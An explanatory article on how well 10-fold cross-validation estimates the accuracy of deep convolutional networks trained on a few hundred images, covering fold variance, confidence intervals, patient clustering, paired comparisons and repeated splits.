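# Is 10-fold cross-validation adequate for evaluating deep convolutional networks trained on small datasets?

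## What does 10-fold cross-validation measure?

Ten-fold cross-validation estimates how accurately a classifier will label new cases, using only the cases already collected. The developer divides the dataset into ten parts, trains the classifier ten times, leaving out a different part each time, and tests each version on the part left out. Each case is used once for testing and nine times for training, which makes the method attractive when data are scarce. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s for much simpler models. Researchers now use it to judge deep convolutional networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand images. The usefulness of the resulting accuracy figure depends first on which quantity it estimates.

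A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. It slides filters, which are small grids of numbers (often 3 × 3), across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A filter's output is high where a certain local pattern occurs. Early filters typically detect edges and colours. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output, which lets the network detect textures and parts of objects. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters, called weights, to reduce errors on labelled images. The weights number in the millions because each filter in a deep layer spans every channel of the layer before it, where a channel is the output of one filter. A single layer of 3 × 3 filters with 256 input and 256 output channels needs 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. AlexNet, the 2012 network that established the approach, has 60 million weights,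 and even the model in *A lightweight CNN for colon cancer tissue classification and visualization* has 4,414,217.

Two hundred images are too few to determine that many numbers, so developers with small datasets rarely start from random weights. Instead, they usually take a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and continue training it on their own images, which is called fine-tuning. Abou Baker, Zengeler and Handmann (2026), in *A Transfer Learning Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, compared two versions of fine-tuning on datasets as small as 245 training images of ants and bees. One version retrains only the final classifying layers and freezes the rest, while the other lets every weight change. According to the literature summarised in *Rethinking Pretraining for Specialized Design Data* (2026), networks that start from pretrained weights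 consistently outperform those that start from random weights when labelled images are few. The other common remedy is augmentation, or training on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images. According to the same paper, augmentation brings larger relative gains on smaller datasets.

### The procedure on 200 images

Suppose the dataset holds 200 microscope images, half of healthy tissue and half of diseased tissue. Ten-fold cross-validation then goes as follows.

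1. Shuffle the images and deal them into ten parts, or folds, of 20 images each.
2. Put fold 1 aside and train a network on the other 180 images.
3. Let that network classify the 20 images of fold 1, and record its answers.
4. Discard the network. Go back to the original starting weights, put fold 2 aside, train on the remaining 180, and test on fold 2. Do the same for folds 3 to 10.
5. Count the correct answers over all ten folds.

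The fresh start in step 4 matters because a network that kept its weights from the previous round would already have trained on the images used to test it. At the end there are ten different networks and 200 out-of-fold predictions, each made by a network that did not train on that image. If 172 of them are correct, the cross-validated accuracy is 86%. When the folds are equal in size, averaging the ten fold accuracies gives the same result as pooling the 200 predictions. A single fold's accuracy can only change in steps of five percentage points, so the ten values usually look uneven. The 86% also has sampling error.

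Normally, none of the ten networks is put into use. Berrar (2024) explains in *Cross-validation* that the final model comes from applying the same learning method to the entire dataset. This final model is an eleventh network, trained on all 200 images, which leaves no images to test it on.

### Where the ten comes from

Using ten folds is a convention with some experimental support. Leo Breiman and colleagues had settled on ten by 1984 for CART, their decision-tree program. People usually cite Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995), which reports more than half a million runs of C4.5, which builds decision trees, and Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. Kohavi used six real datasets and a seventh with random labels. The real datasets each had more than 500 cases, so he could draw a small training sample, cross-validate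 within it, and use the many remaining cases to measure the true accuracy.

With two or five folds, the accuracy estimates were too low because the classifiers had trained on much less data than the full sample. Most estimates were reasonably good at ten folds and almost unbiased at twenty. Leave-one-out, where every case is its own fold, made the C4.5 estimates vary more on three of the seven datasets. Kohavi therefore recommended ten folds with stratification, so that each fold has roughly the same class proportions as the whole dataset.

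His example of what can go wrong without stratification uses a classic dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. A classifier that always predicts the most common species in its training set should be right a third of the time. Leave-one-out estimates its accuracy at 0%, because removing a flower makes its species the least common in the training set, so the classifier never predicts it. All 150 folds score zero, so the result also looks perfectly stable. With ten stratified folds, each training set has 45 flowers per species, and the estimate is one third.

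Kohavi recommended ten folds for choosing among classifiers, a narrower purpose than the method later served. An error that lowers every candidate's estimated accuracy equally does not change their ranking, but an accuracy figure reported in its own right has to meet a stricter standard. Unlike deep networks, the two algorithms he tested have no random starting weights, and they have far fewer settings to tune. Martin and Hirschberg (1996), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates*, separately favoured ten folds or more, but that too was long before networks of this kind. The case for ten folds may well carry over to deep networks, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

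### The procedure and the model

Accuracy can describe either a trained model or a training procedure, and the difference matters with small datasets. A trained model is one network with fixed weights. A training procedure is everything that turns a training set into such a network: the architecture, the pretrained weights, the augmentation, the random initialisation and the choice of hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not learn as weights). Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, also count early stopping and any internal tuning as part of the procedure, provided these steps use only the training data.

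Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the distinction with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells puts the same fixed classifier into every unit, and its customers care how good that classifier is. A company whose email program learns to filter each user's junk mail sells a learning algorithm, and needs to know how well that algorithm does on average across many users' mail.

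The generalisation accuracy of a trained model is its share of correct answers on unlimited new cases from the same source as the data. Write acc(f) for the generalisation accuracy of a model f, and A(D) for the model that procedure A produces from a training set D. The accuracy of the procedure at training size n is then an average,

Acc(A, n) = E[ acc(A(D)) ],

taken over all the training sets of n images that the source might have supplied and over the procedure's own randomness. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define the same two quantities in terms of error and warn against treating them as interchangeable. In the example of the 200 images, the developer would like to know acc(f) for the eleventh network. Ten-fold cross-validation estimates Acc(A, 180).

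One gap between the two is the missing tenth of the data. It usually makes the estimate slightly pessimistic, because networks tend to improve with more images. Dietterich points out that correcting for this gap requires assuming that performance changes smoothly with training size. A developer can check the trend at smaller sizes, say 100 and 140 images, but not at 200. The estimate can also be optimistic if accuracy falls with more data, as it did by more than 4% for Naive Bayes on one of the datasets Kohavi examined. The gap could be noticeable for a network whose accuracy is still climbing steeply at 180 images, but otherwise it is probably the smaller worry.

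The other gap is between average performance across datasets and the performance of one particular model. Textbooks tend to overlook it, and Berrar's article also describes the cross-validated average as an estimate of the final model's performance. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) examined whether the average tracks that performance. If a thousand laboratories each collected a dataset from the same source, trained a final model on it and cross-validated, some would get better models by chance. Ideally, those laboratories would also get higher cross-validation scores. For linear regression, Bates and colleagues proved that the correlation between a model's true error and its cross-validated error goes to zero as the numbers of cases and input variables grow in proportion. In the strongest version of their result, if two laboratories' datasets share the same inputs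 and differ only in the noise in the outcomes, each laboratory could judge its own model just as well by the other's cross-validation result.

The reason is specific to least-squares regression. There the true error of the model depends only on its fitted coefficients, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals (what is left over after the fit), and with normally distributed noise these two are statistically independent once the inputs are given. The practical consequence is an extra term in the error. The expected squared distance between the cross-validation result and the final model's true error is approximately

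bias² + variance of the cross-validation result + variance of the true error from one trained model to another.

The first two terms make up the error in estimating the procedure's average accuracy, and the third is added when estimating the accuracy of a particular model. How much the third term matters depends on how much accuracy varies among the models the procedure produces. The average is a good guide to any one network if nearly all of them score between 85% and 87%, but a poor guide if they range from 78% to 92%.

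The proof covers ordinary least squares with well-behaved noise, not convolutional networks, and the distinction fades when a model has few parameters and plenty of data. Bates and colleagues do cite earlier observations of the same weak correlation. Kohavi's paper says the score is an unbiased estimate of the final model's accuracy if deleting any one fold leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, because all ten models then behave like the final one. A network fine-tuned on a few hundred images is unlikely to be that stable. Dietterich noted that a neural network's result depends critically on its random starting weights, and pretraining reduces this dependence without removing it, since the new classifying layer still starts at random. It is therefore safer to read a 10-fold figure as an estimate of average performance than as an estimate of the final network's performance.

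Luo and Barber prove that no test that treats the training procedure as a black box can do much to certify its average accuracy unless the available data are many times larger than the training size in question. With 200 images, 10-fold cross-validation trains on 180, so the available data are only slightly larger than the training size. Evaluating one trained model is easier, but it requires a held-out test set, which the developer sets aside at the start and uses once at the end. People with only 200 images are reluctant to set any aside.

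### Two kinds of overfitting

Out-of-fold accuracy already reflects the effect of ordinary overfitting, which is a common objection to small-sample results. Overfitting in this sense means fitting peculiarities of the training data that do not recur in new data. Berrar illustrates this with a polynomial of degree n − 1, which passes exactly through n points, noise included, and is then likely to miss the next one. Similarly, a network with millions of weights can reach 100% accuracy on 180 training images by storing incidental details. Those details don't help it classify the 20 images in the left-out fold, so the out-of-fold accuracy drops. A network that scores 100% on the training images and 74% out of fold has overfitted, and the 74% is its accuracy with the effect of that overfitting included.

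Kohavi describes the extreme case of a classifier that memorises its training set, applied to a two-class dataset with random labels. It scores 100% on the training data, but its real accuracy is 50%. The .632 bootstrap, a rival estimation method that mixes training accuracy into the result, gives 0.632 × 50 + 0.368 × 100, or about 68%. Cross-validation counts only cases outside the training set, so its estimate is near 50%.

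Overfitting can also mean overfitting the evaluation itself, which raises the score. If a developer cross-validates forty combinations of learning rate and augmentation on the same ten folds and reports the best, some combinations will suit these 200 images by chance, and the winner's score will include that luck. Berrar calls this an optimistic bias, since the same folds were used both to choose the combination and to measure its accuracy. Data leakage, where training uses information that would not be available for a new case, generally raises the score too, for instance when two photographs of one patient land on opposite sides of a split. In either case, out-of-fold accuracy rises even if accuracy on new images does not, and the 200 predictions alone can't show whether the network has improved. Anyone concerned about overfitting in a cross-validated study should therefore say which kind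 they mean, because the score already reflects ordinary overfitting but can't be used to detect this kind.

### What has to be true of the data

Both Kohavi and Bates et al. assume that cases are drawn independently from one distribution and that future cases come from the same distribution.

Independence means that each image is a separate draw from the source. This is nearly true of 200 photographs of 200 patients recruited without regard to one another, but not of 200 photographs of 25 patients.

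The test folds must also stay untouched. According to Eve and colleagues, everything the procedure uses must come from the training part of the split. This includes the images used to update the weights and the data used to decide when to stop training, which saved version of the network to keep, and how to normalise the pixel values. The condition also applies to the developer's choices, so changing the architecture after seeing the fold scores and then rerunning the cross-validation violates it.

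Finally, the future cases have to resemble the collected ones. Generalisation accuracy is relative to a source, so if all 200 images came from one microscope in one hospital, the 86% applies to that microscope and to that hospital's patients and labelling practices. Reshuffling the folds cannot check this condition, because every fold comes from the same collection. Checking it requires an external test set of images from somewhere else.

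## How large is the error of a 10-fold result on a few hundred images?

Another 200 images from the same microscope would give a different score, even if nothing else changed. Part of this error follows the same arithmetic as an opinion poll. If a network with true accuracy p classifies n independent images, the share it gets right has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

and about 95% of such shares fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. At 90% accuracy, this 95% margin is 5.9 percentage points for 100 images, 4.2 for 200 and 1.9 for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. For the network that got 172 of 200 images right, or 86%, the margin is 4.8 points, so the range runs from about 81% to 91%.

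A single fold is much noisier. With 20 images and a true accuracy of 90%, sampling alone gives the fold's score a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. If ten equally good networks each classified 20 independent images, at least one would have a perfect score about 73% of the time, and at least one would score 80% or lower about 76% of the time. Fold scores between 80% and 100% therefore do not show that a network is unstable, and the best fold's score is almost no evidence of how good the network can be.

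The formula assumes one fixed network. Ten-fold cross-validation involves ten networks that learned from overlapping data, so the real error is usually larger.

### Errors measured against 10,000 new cases

Measuring the whole error requires knowing the true accuracy, which is possible in a simulation. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) generated small two-class datasets on which a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, would be right about 75% of the time. He cross-validated the classifier on each dataset, then trained it on the full dataset and tested it on 10,000 new cases from the same source. He repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset size.

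With 100 cases, the cross-validated accuracy was up to about 10 percentage points above or below the true accuracy. The table shows the leave-one-out results next to the error estimated by the usual formula from the spread of scores across folds.

| Cases | Error predicted from the spread across folds | Error measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 points |
| 100 | ±7.4 points | ±10.3 points |
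| 300 | ±4.1 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.9 points |

These ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so one result in ten falls outside them. A 95% range would be about a fifth wider, or roughly 12 points either way at 100 cases.

Varoquaux tested linear models, not deep networks, and used leave-one-out and repeated random splits instead of ten folds. Much of the result should still carry over, because most of the error came from the sampling of test cases. When he replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule for the simulated data, fixed in advance, the errors were very similar. A better classifier reduces this sampling error only by being more accurate. With 100 cases, the 90% range from sampling alone is 68% to 82% for a true accuracy of 75%, and 85% to 95% for a true accuracy of 90%. A deep network adds variation from its random starting weights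 and its sensitivity to individual training images, so at the same accuracy its error is probably at least as large as that of the linear models.

Test sets this small give noisy scores even without cross-validation. In a Kaggle competition, entrants trained models to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans of 86 people. The organisers scored each entry on 30 other people and again on a further 28. Varoquaux found that an entry's two scores could differ by about 15 points either way. That difference includes the errors of both scores, so the error of each is smaller. Varoquaux divides the difference by 2, but if the two errors are independent and of similar size, the divisor should be √2, which gives about 11 points.

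Varoquaux also found signs of these errors in published studies. The 642 brain-imaging studies he surveyed had a median of 89 samples, and in the reviews he drew on, reported accuracy often fell as the sample grew. More training data should make a classifier better, so the decline suggests selective reporting. Small samples produce more extreme scores, and researchers and journals tend to publish the high ones. Varoquaux accepts that large studies may also include more varied patients and scanners, which makes the task harder and could explain some of the decline. But he cites an autism study in which pooling data from many sites improved the predictions.

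### Why ten folds are not ten experiments

Dividing the standard deviation of the ten fold scores by √10 gives a correct error bar only if the folds are independent experiments, and in cross-validation they are not. With 200 images, any two of the ten networks share 160 of their 180 training images. Each mislabeled image counts as an error in its own fold and is also a wrong training example for the other nine networks, so a few such images can lower several fold scores together.

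Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out the variance that results. Score each of the n images 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let m be the number of images in a fold. The variance of the cross-validated error is then

σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ.

Here σ² is the variance of a single image's score, and ω is the covariance between the scores of two images in the same fold, which the same network classified. The covariance between the scores of two images in different folds is γ. The networks that classified those two images share most of their training images, and each trained on the other's test fold. The binomial margin includes only the σ² term. The spread of the fold scores also reflects ω, but not γ.

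For 200 images in ten folds, the expression becomes

0.005 σ² + 0.095 ω + 0.9 γ.

The weight on γ is 180 times the weight on σ² because so many pairs of images are in different folds. A correlation of only 0.006 between such images would add as much variance as the binomial term, but would be too weak to detect in 200 predictions.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based on the scores from one cross-validation can estimate this variance without bias for every possible distribution. They show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of two scores. Let a be the total weight on products of a score with itself, b the weight on pairs in the same fold, and c the weight on pairs in different folds. Matching the variance requires a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But the expected value of every product also contains the square of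 the average error, which cancels only if a + b + c = 0, so no choice of weights works. Intuitively, one run of cross-validation yields one overall average, and you can't tell from a single number how much it would vary. Repeating the splits on the same images doesn't solve this, because it adds no independent data.

The theorem does not rule out useful estimators with a slight bias, so the size of the bias matters in practice. In simulations of ten-fold cross-validation of linear regression with 30 input variables, Bengio and Grandvalet found that γ accounted for much of the variance when samples were small. When about 5% of the cases were outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 cases per fitted parameter.

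Confidence intervals for classifiers also missed the true value too often. Bates and colleagues simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 90 cases with 1,000 input variables, only four of which mattered. Ordinary 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider. *Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) adapted Varoquaux's simulation to AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. With 300 cases and three folds, 95% intervals based on the fold scores contained the true value only 79.7% of the time.

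### Widening the standard error

One remedy is to multiply the usual standard error by a fixed factor. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, considered J random splits of a dataset, each with n₁ training cases and n₂ test cases. If S² is the variance of the J test scores, the usual squared standard error is S²/J. They replace it with

(1/J + n₂/n₁) S².

For ten folds, n₂/n₁ is 1/9. The bracket rises from 0.100 to 0.211, which makes the standard error about 1.45 times as large.

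Suppose the ten folds of the 200-image example score 95, 75, 90, 85, 100, 80, 85, 75, 90 and 85%. Their mean is 86% and their standard deviation is 8.1 points, close to the 7.8 that sampling alone would produce. The usual standard error is 8.1/√10, or 2.6 points, and the corrected one is 3.7. With ten scores, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 (from Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The margin of error is therefore 5.8 points without the correction and 8.4 with it, so the corrected interval runs from about 78% to 94%.

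The factor is an approximation because the exact correction depends on the correlation ρ between the scores of two splits, which is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio assumed that whether a classifier gets a case right depends on the case and the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. Under this assumption, the scores of two random splits are correlated only because some cases land in both test sets. Then ρ = n₂/(n₁ + n₂), and the correction term ρ/(1 − ρ) equals n₂/n₁.

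In 10-fold cross-validation the test folds never overlap, so under the same assumption the fold scores would be uncorrelated and no correction would be needed. The dependence between folds comes from their training sets, and the approximation leaves that dependence out. For ten folds the factor of 1.45 is therefore a heuristic. It widens the interval by a plausible amount, but its justification applies to designs whose test sets overlap. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, also call it heuristic and list the method among those without a theoretical guarantee. Bates and colleagues object that it uses only the sample size and the spread of the errors, and so does not address the covariance that causes the problem.

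Nadeau and Bengio compared tests with and without the correction on 500 samples of 300 cases, drawn from a collection of 20,000 images of letters described by numerical features. The hypotheses concerned the error of a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. The factor can also be too large. Eve and colleagues found that additional random splits reduced the noise by more than the approximation predicts, which suggests that the approximation sometimes overstates the correlation.

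For 200 independent images and an accuracy near 90%, multiplying the binomial margin of 4.2 points by 1.45 gives about 6 points either way. The leave-one-out error that Varoquaux measured is also about 6 points when scaled to the same sample size, accuracy and 95% level. The agreement is partly luck, but 6 to 8 points is a more realistic margin for such a result than 4.

According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 that the narrower interval, which is based on the pooled errors, is valid in large samples for the average error of the ten networks actually trained. The proof also requires a stable training procedure, which is doubtful with 180 training images, and the interval describes ten networks that the developer is about to discard.

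Bates and colleagues offer a more principled alternative. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the other nine, and compare the result with the error on the fold set aside. They then average the squared differences over many splits and subtract the noise of the left-out fold to estimate how far cross-validation tends to be from the true error. They call this nested cross-validation, though that name more often refers to a method of tuning. Intervals built this way came much closer to their stated reliability. But they used 200 random splits into ten folds, which means about 20,000 rounds of training, and that is impractical for most deep networks, though quick for logistic regression.

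### Which interval to use in small samples

Several standard methods can turn a count of correct answers into an interval once a network is fixed and its test images are independent. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 12 medical classification tasks with 19 trained models each. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They then drew samples of a given size from that distribution, typically 10,000 of them, computed an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the true performance.

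The familiar Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, performed poorly in small samples. If a network gets 20 out of 20 images right, for example, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval covers the true accuracies that would make the observed count reasonably likely, which in this example gives 84% to 100%. With only ten cases, the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time in the typical task.

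The main alternative is the bootstrap, which draws cases from the test set with replacement, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile version uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With ten cases, that interval contained the true accuracy 91% of the time, and a more elaborate version called BCa, the default in the Python library SciPy, did so 88% of the time. The Wilson interval's advantage became negligible above about 25 cases. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, was reliable but wider than necessary.

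For plain accuracy on 200 images, the choice between Wilson and Wald intervals hardly matters. With 172 correct answers, the Wilson interval is 80.5% to 90.1%, and the Wald interval is 81.2% to 90.8%. The width of the intervals is the bigger problem. André and colleagues found that classification typically needed about 250 cases for an interval 10 percentage points wide.

The choice of interval method matters more for other measures and for unbalanced data. The Wilson formula applies only to simple proportions, so AUROC needs a bootstrap or its own formula. The percentile bootstrap needed about three times as many cases to reach 94% reliability for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, as it did for plain accuracy. With 50 test cases, all of the bootstrap's severe failures for plain accuracy came from unbalanced datasets, as did 18 of its 23 severe failures for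 balanced accuracy. No interval method can compensate for a class with very few cases. If only ten of 200 images show disease and the network finds nine of them, the Wilson interval for the share it detects runs from 60% to 98%.

The noise described so far comes from testing a finished model. Computing an interval from 200 pooled out-of-fold predictions assumes that one network made them all, so the interval leaves out the dependence between folds.

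### Several images from one patient

Medical datasets often contain many images per patient. One public collection of brain-tumour scans has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 per patient. If a network gets one slice of a tumour wrong, it will probably get the neighbouring slices wrong too, so 13 slices from one patient carry less information than 13 slices from different patients.

The loss depends on r, the correlation between the scores of two slices from the same patient. The average of k scores with correlation r has a variance of σ²/k multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing the number of slices by this last factor gives an effective sample size:

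n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With k = 13.15 and an assumed, purely illustrative correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 7.1, and the 3,064 slices count as roughly 430 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the binomial margin grows from 1.1 points to 2.8. If a patient's slices were always all classified correctly or all misclassified, the effective size would be close to 233, the number of patients. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be nearly 1,400. The formula also assumes that every patient has the same number of slices. When the numbers are uneven, the effective sample is usually smaller.

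A small collection of 200 photographs, eight from each of 25 patients, is equivalent to about 44 independent photographs if the correlation is again 0.5. At 86% accuracy, the margin is then about 10 points instead of 4.8. André and colleagues also warn that ignoring such clusters generally makes intervals too narrow, though they did not measure by how much.

Resampling by patient avoids having to guess the correlation. For the brain scans, the procedure is:

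1. Draw 233 patients at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the slices of each patient drawn, with the out-of-fold predictions already made for them, and compute the accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.

Resampling by patient keeps each patient's slices together, so the interval reflects how similar their scores are. A bootstrap that draws individual slices would ignore this similarity and produce an interval that is far too narrow. However, resampling by patient reuses the same predictions each time, so it does not measure how the networks would have differed if they had trained on other patients. It is also unreliable with very few patients, since 25 people may not represent the variety among future patients.

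This calculation corrects the error bar but not the accuracy itself, which leakage between slices of the same patient can still inflate.

### Comparing two networks on the same folds

Separate error bars can mislead when researchers compare two networks. Suppose network A gets 172 of the 200 images right and network B gets 180, using the same ten folds. The scores are 86% and 90%, and their margins of error overlap. Treating the scores as if they came from different sets of images gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of 6.4, which looks inconclusive.

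But both networks classified the same images. If the sample contains many difficult ones, both scores fall, and the difference between them barely changes. A paired analysis therefore counts only the images on which the networks disagree. If only B is right on ten images and only A is right on two, the difference is still 4 points, but its margin of error is now about 3.4. By McNemar's test, chance alone would split 12 disagreements at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. If the networks instead disagreed on 40 images, 24 in favour of B and 16 in favour of A, the accuracies would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. Comparing the networks thus requires their predictions for each image.

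Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise than either accuracy on its own. Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in a certain sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of one. But pairing does not make the folds independent. Bengio and Grandvalet's variance formula and theorem also apply to the differences between two algorithms, because both train on the same overlapping sets. McNemar's test treats the 200 images as independent and the networks as fixed, so its 4% figure somewhat overstates the evidence that the two training procedures differ.

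Another option is to subtract A's score from B's in each fold and apply Nadeau and Bengio's correction to the ten differences, again as a heuristic. In their simulations, the uncorrected version of this test produced far too many false positives. If there are several images per patient, the paired analysis should also resample whole patients and keep both networks' predictions together in each draw.

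## Do more folds, repeated splits or a single held-out set do better?

A developer who finds a margin of 6 to 8 points too wide but cannot collect more images can change the number of folds, repeat cross-validation several times on fresh shuffles, or use a single held-out test set. The table compares these options for 200 images and a true accuracy of 90%. The last column gives the 95% margin due only to the sampling of test images, so it leaves out the dependence between folds.

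| Method | Training images per network | Networks to train | Tests per image | Margin from test sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 160 | 1 | 1 for 40 images, 0 for the rest | ±9.3 points |
| 5-fold | 160 | 5 | 1 | ±4.2 points |
| 10-fold | 180 | 10 | 1 | ±4.2 points |
| 10-fold, five rounds | 180 | 50 | 5 | ±3.2 to 4.0 points |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 200 | 1 | ±4.2 points |

The range for five rounds depends on how often different networks misclassify the same images.

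### Five folds, ten folds or one image per fold

One round of cross-validation tests every image once, so the number of folds mainly affects how much data each network trains on. This matters more when accuracy is still rising quickly with more data. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, fine-tuned a network on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network classified about 42% of new photographs correctly after training on 2,000 images, 56% after 5,000 and 62% after 10,000. If accuracy rises evenly with each doubling between those sizes, training on 80% of the data, as in five-fold cross-validation, lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points between 2,000 and 5,000 images and 2 points between 5,000 and 10,000. Training on 90%, as in ten-fold, lowers it by about half as much. Ten folds are therefore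 worth the extra training when the learning curve is steep, and five are enough when it is nearly flat.

Leave-one-out almost removes this bias, but it takes 200 trainings to get one prediction per image. Twenty rounds of 10-fold cross-validation take the same number of trainings and give 20 predictions per image. Leave-one-out is also awkward for AUROC, which is calculated by comparing positive cases with negative ones. Each fold has only one image, so the developer has to pool scores from 200 networks, and a score of 0.7 from one network may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

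Neither Buturović nor Eve and colleagues tested leave-one-out, so the arguments against using it for deep networks are the computation it requires and the unstable results Kohavi saw with decision trees. It could still make sense for a dataset so small that holding out a tenth of it would severely impair training.

### What repeated splits add

Repeating cross-validation means reshuffling the images, splitting them into new folds and training a new set of networks. A common rule of thumb is to stop once every image has been in a test fold. Eve and colleagues checked this rule on networks whose true accuracy they could measure almost exactly.

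Their image experiment used PatchCamelyon, a public collection of small lymph-node tissue patches labelled by whether they contain metastatic cancer. They drew 500 patches, treated them as the whole dataset, and split them at random 20 times. In each split they used 300 patches to train the weights, 100 to choose which epoch's weights to keep, and 100 as the test set. They did this with three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuning every layer. Each finished network then classified 244,912 other patches, which gave its true accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Eve and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 different draws of 500 patches.

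The error they studied is the difference between the average test score and the average true accuracy of the same networks. To describe how much this error shrinks with more splits, they define the *sample gain*. If N is the size of the single test set that would give the same error variance as K splits with n test images each, then

G = N / n.

A gain of 5 with 100-image test sets means that the K splits are as precise as one split with 500 test images.

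The text experiment followed the same plan. Language networks predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews, from one to five. Each small dataset had 1,250 reviews, with 250 used for testing in each split.

| Network | Task | Gain, 5 splits | Gain, 10 splits | Gain, 20 splits (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Tissue patches | 4.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 (5.7–11.9) |
| MobileNetV2 | Tissue patches | 4.6 | 6.2 | 7.6 (5.4–12.2) |
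| WideResNet101 | Tissue patches | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 (7.9–16.7) |
| BERT | Reviews | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 (5.2–11.1) |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Reviews | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 (7.9–16.7) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reviews | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 (4.3–9.8) |

The intervals are wide, and the estimates are probably a little high. In simulations with 50 runs, the method typically overstated the gain by 3 to 14%, and its 95% intervals contained the reference value only about 90% of the time.

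Some of the growth between 5 and 20 splits comes from better coverage, since five random splits with 20% test sets leave about a third of the images untested. Repeated 5-fold cross-validation is a fairer check of the rule of thumb because its first five trainings test every image. Eve and colleagues ran it on datasets of 300 patches. Between the first round and the fourth, the gain rose from 3.9 to 7.1 for MobileNetV2 and from 5.0 to 8.5 for WideResNet101, but only from 6.3 to 6.6 for DenseNet121. Repetition therefore usually helped even after every image had been tested once, though not reliably for every network.

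The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the gain, so it shrinks more slowly than the gain grows. When DenseNet121's gain rose from 4.7 to 7.8 in the main experiment, its margin from testing fell by about 22%, but this took four times as much training. Very long runs reduce the margin even less for the extra training. In a simulated regression task, going from 20 to 200 splits raised the gain from 6.8 to 9.9 for a small neural network and from 4.1 to 4.8 for ridge regression, a stable linear method.

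### Predicting the gain from the first few splits

Repetition helps most when different networks make different mistakes. Take two networks from different splits, and look only at the images that were in both test sets. Let r be the correlation between their errors on those images. It is 1 if both networks always miss the same images, and 0 if a miss by one tells you nothing about the other. If each test set is a fraction t of the data, two random test sets have on average a fraction t of their images in common, so the correlation between their scores is about

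w = t × r.

Eve and colleagues call w the redundancy. The effective-sample-size formula for several images from one patient applies here too, with splits in place of images:

G = K / (1 + (K − 1)w).

For random 90/10 splits, t = 0.1. If r is 0.5, then w = 0.05, and the gain is 6.9 after 10 splits and 14.5 after 50. If r is 0.9, then w = 0.09, and the gains are 5.5 and 9.2. The gain cannot exceed 1/w, which is 20 when r is 0.5 and about 11 when r is 0.9.

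For the same number of trainings, complete rounds of 10-fold cross-validation do slightly better than random splits. Ten random splits leave about 35% of the images untested, while ten folds test every image, which gives a gain of about 10 by the same reasoning. Five complete rounds, or 50 trainings, give a gain of about 16.7 for r = 0.5 and 10.9 for r = 0.9. For 200 images at 90% accuracy, those gains correspond to the margins of 3.2 and 4.0 points in the first table.

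The formula does not account for the fact that an image that tests one network helps to train another. This can make the errors of different splits either more or less alike, and nobody can estimate the effect from the small dataset alone. Even so, the formula did fairly well on the tissue patches. Over 12 combinations of network and training size, the predicted gains for accuracy were 0.75 to 1.29 times the measured ones.

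In those 12 combinations, w was between 0.03 and 0.10 with t = 0.2, so r was roughly 0.14 to 0.48. The misclassified patches varied a lot from network to network, which is why repetition helped so much, but this variation is also a sign of unstable training. A network that starts from well-suited pretrained weights and reaches 97% accuracy might misclassify the same few images every time, in which case repetition would help less.

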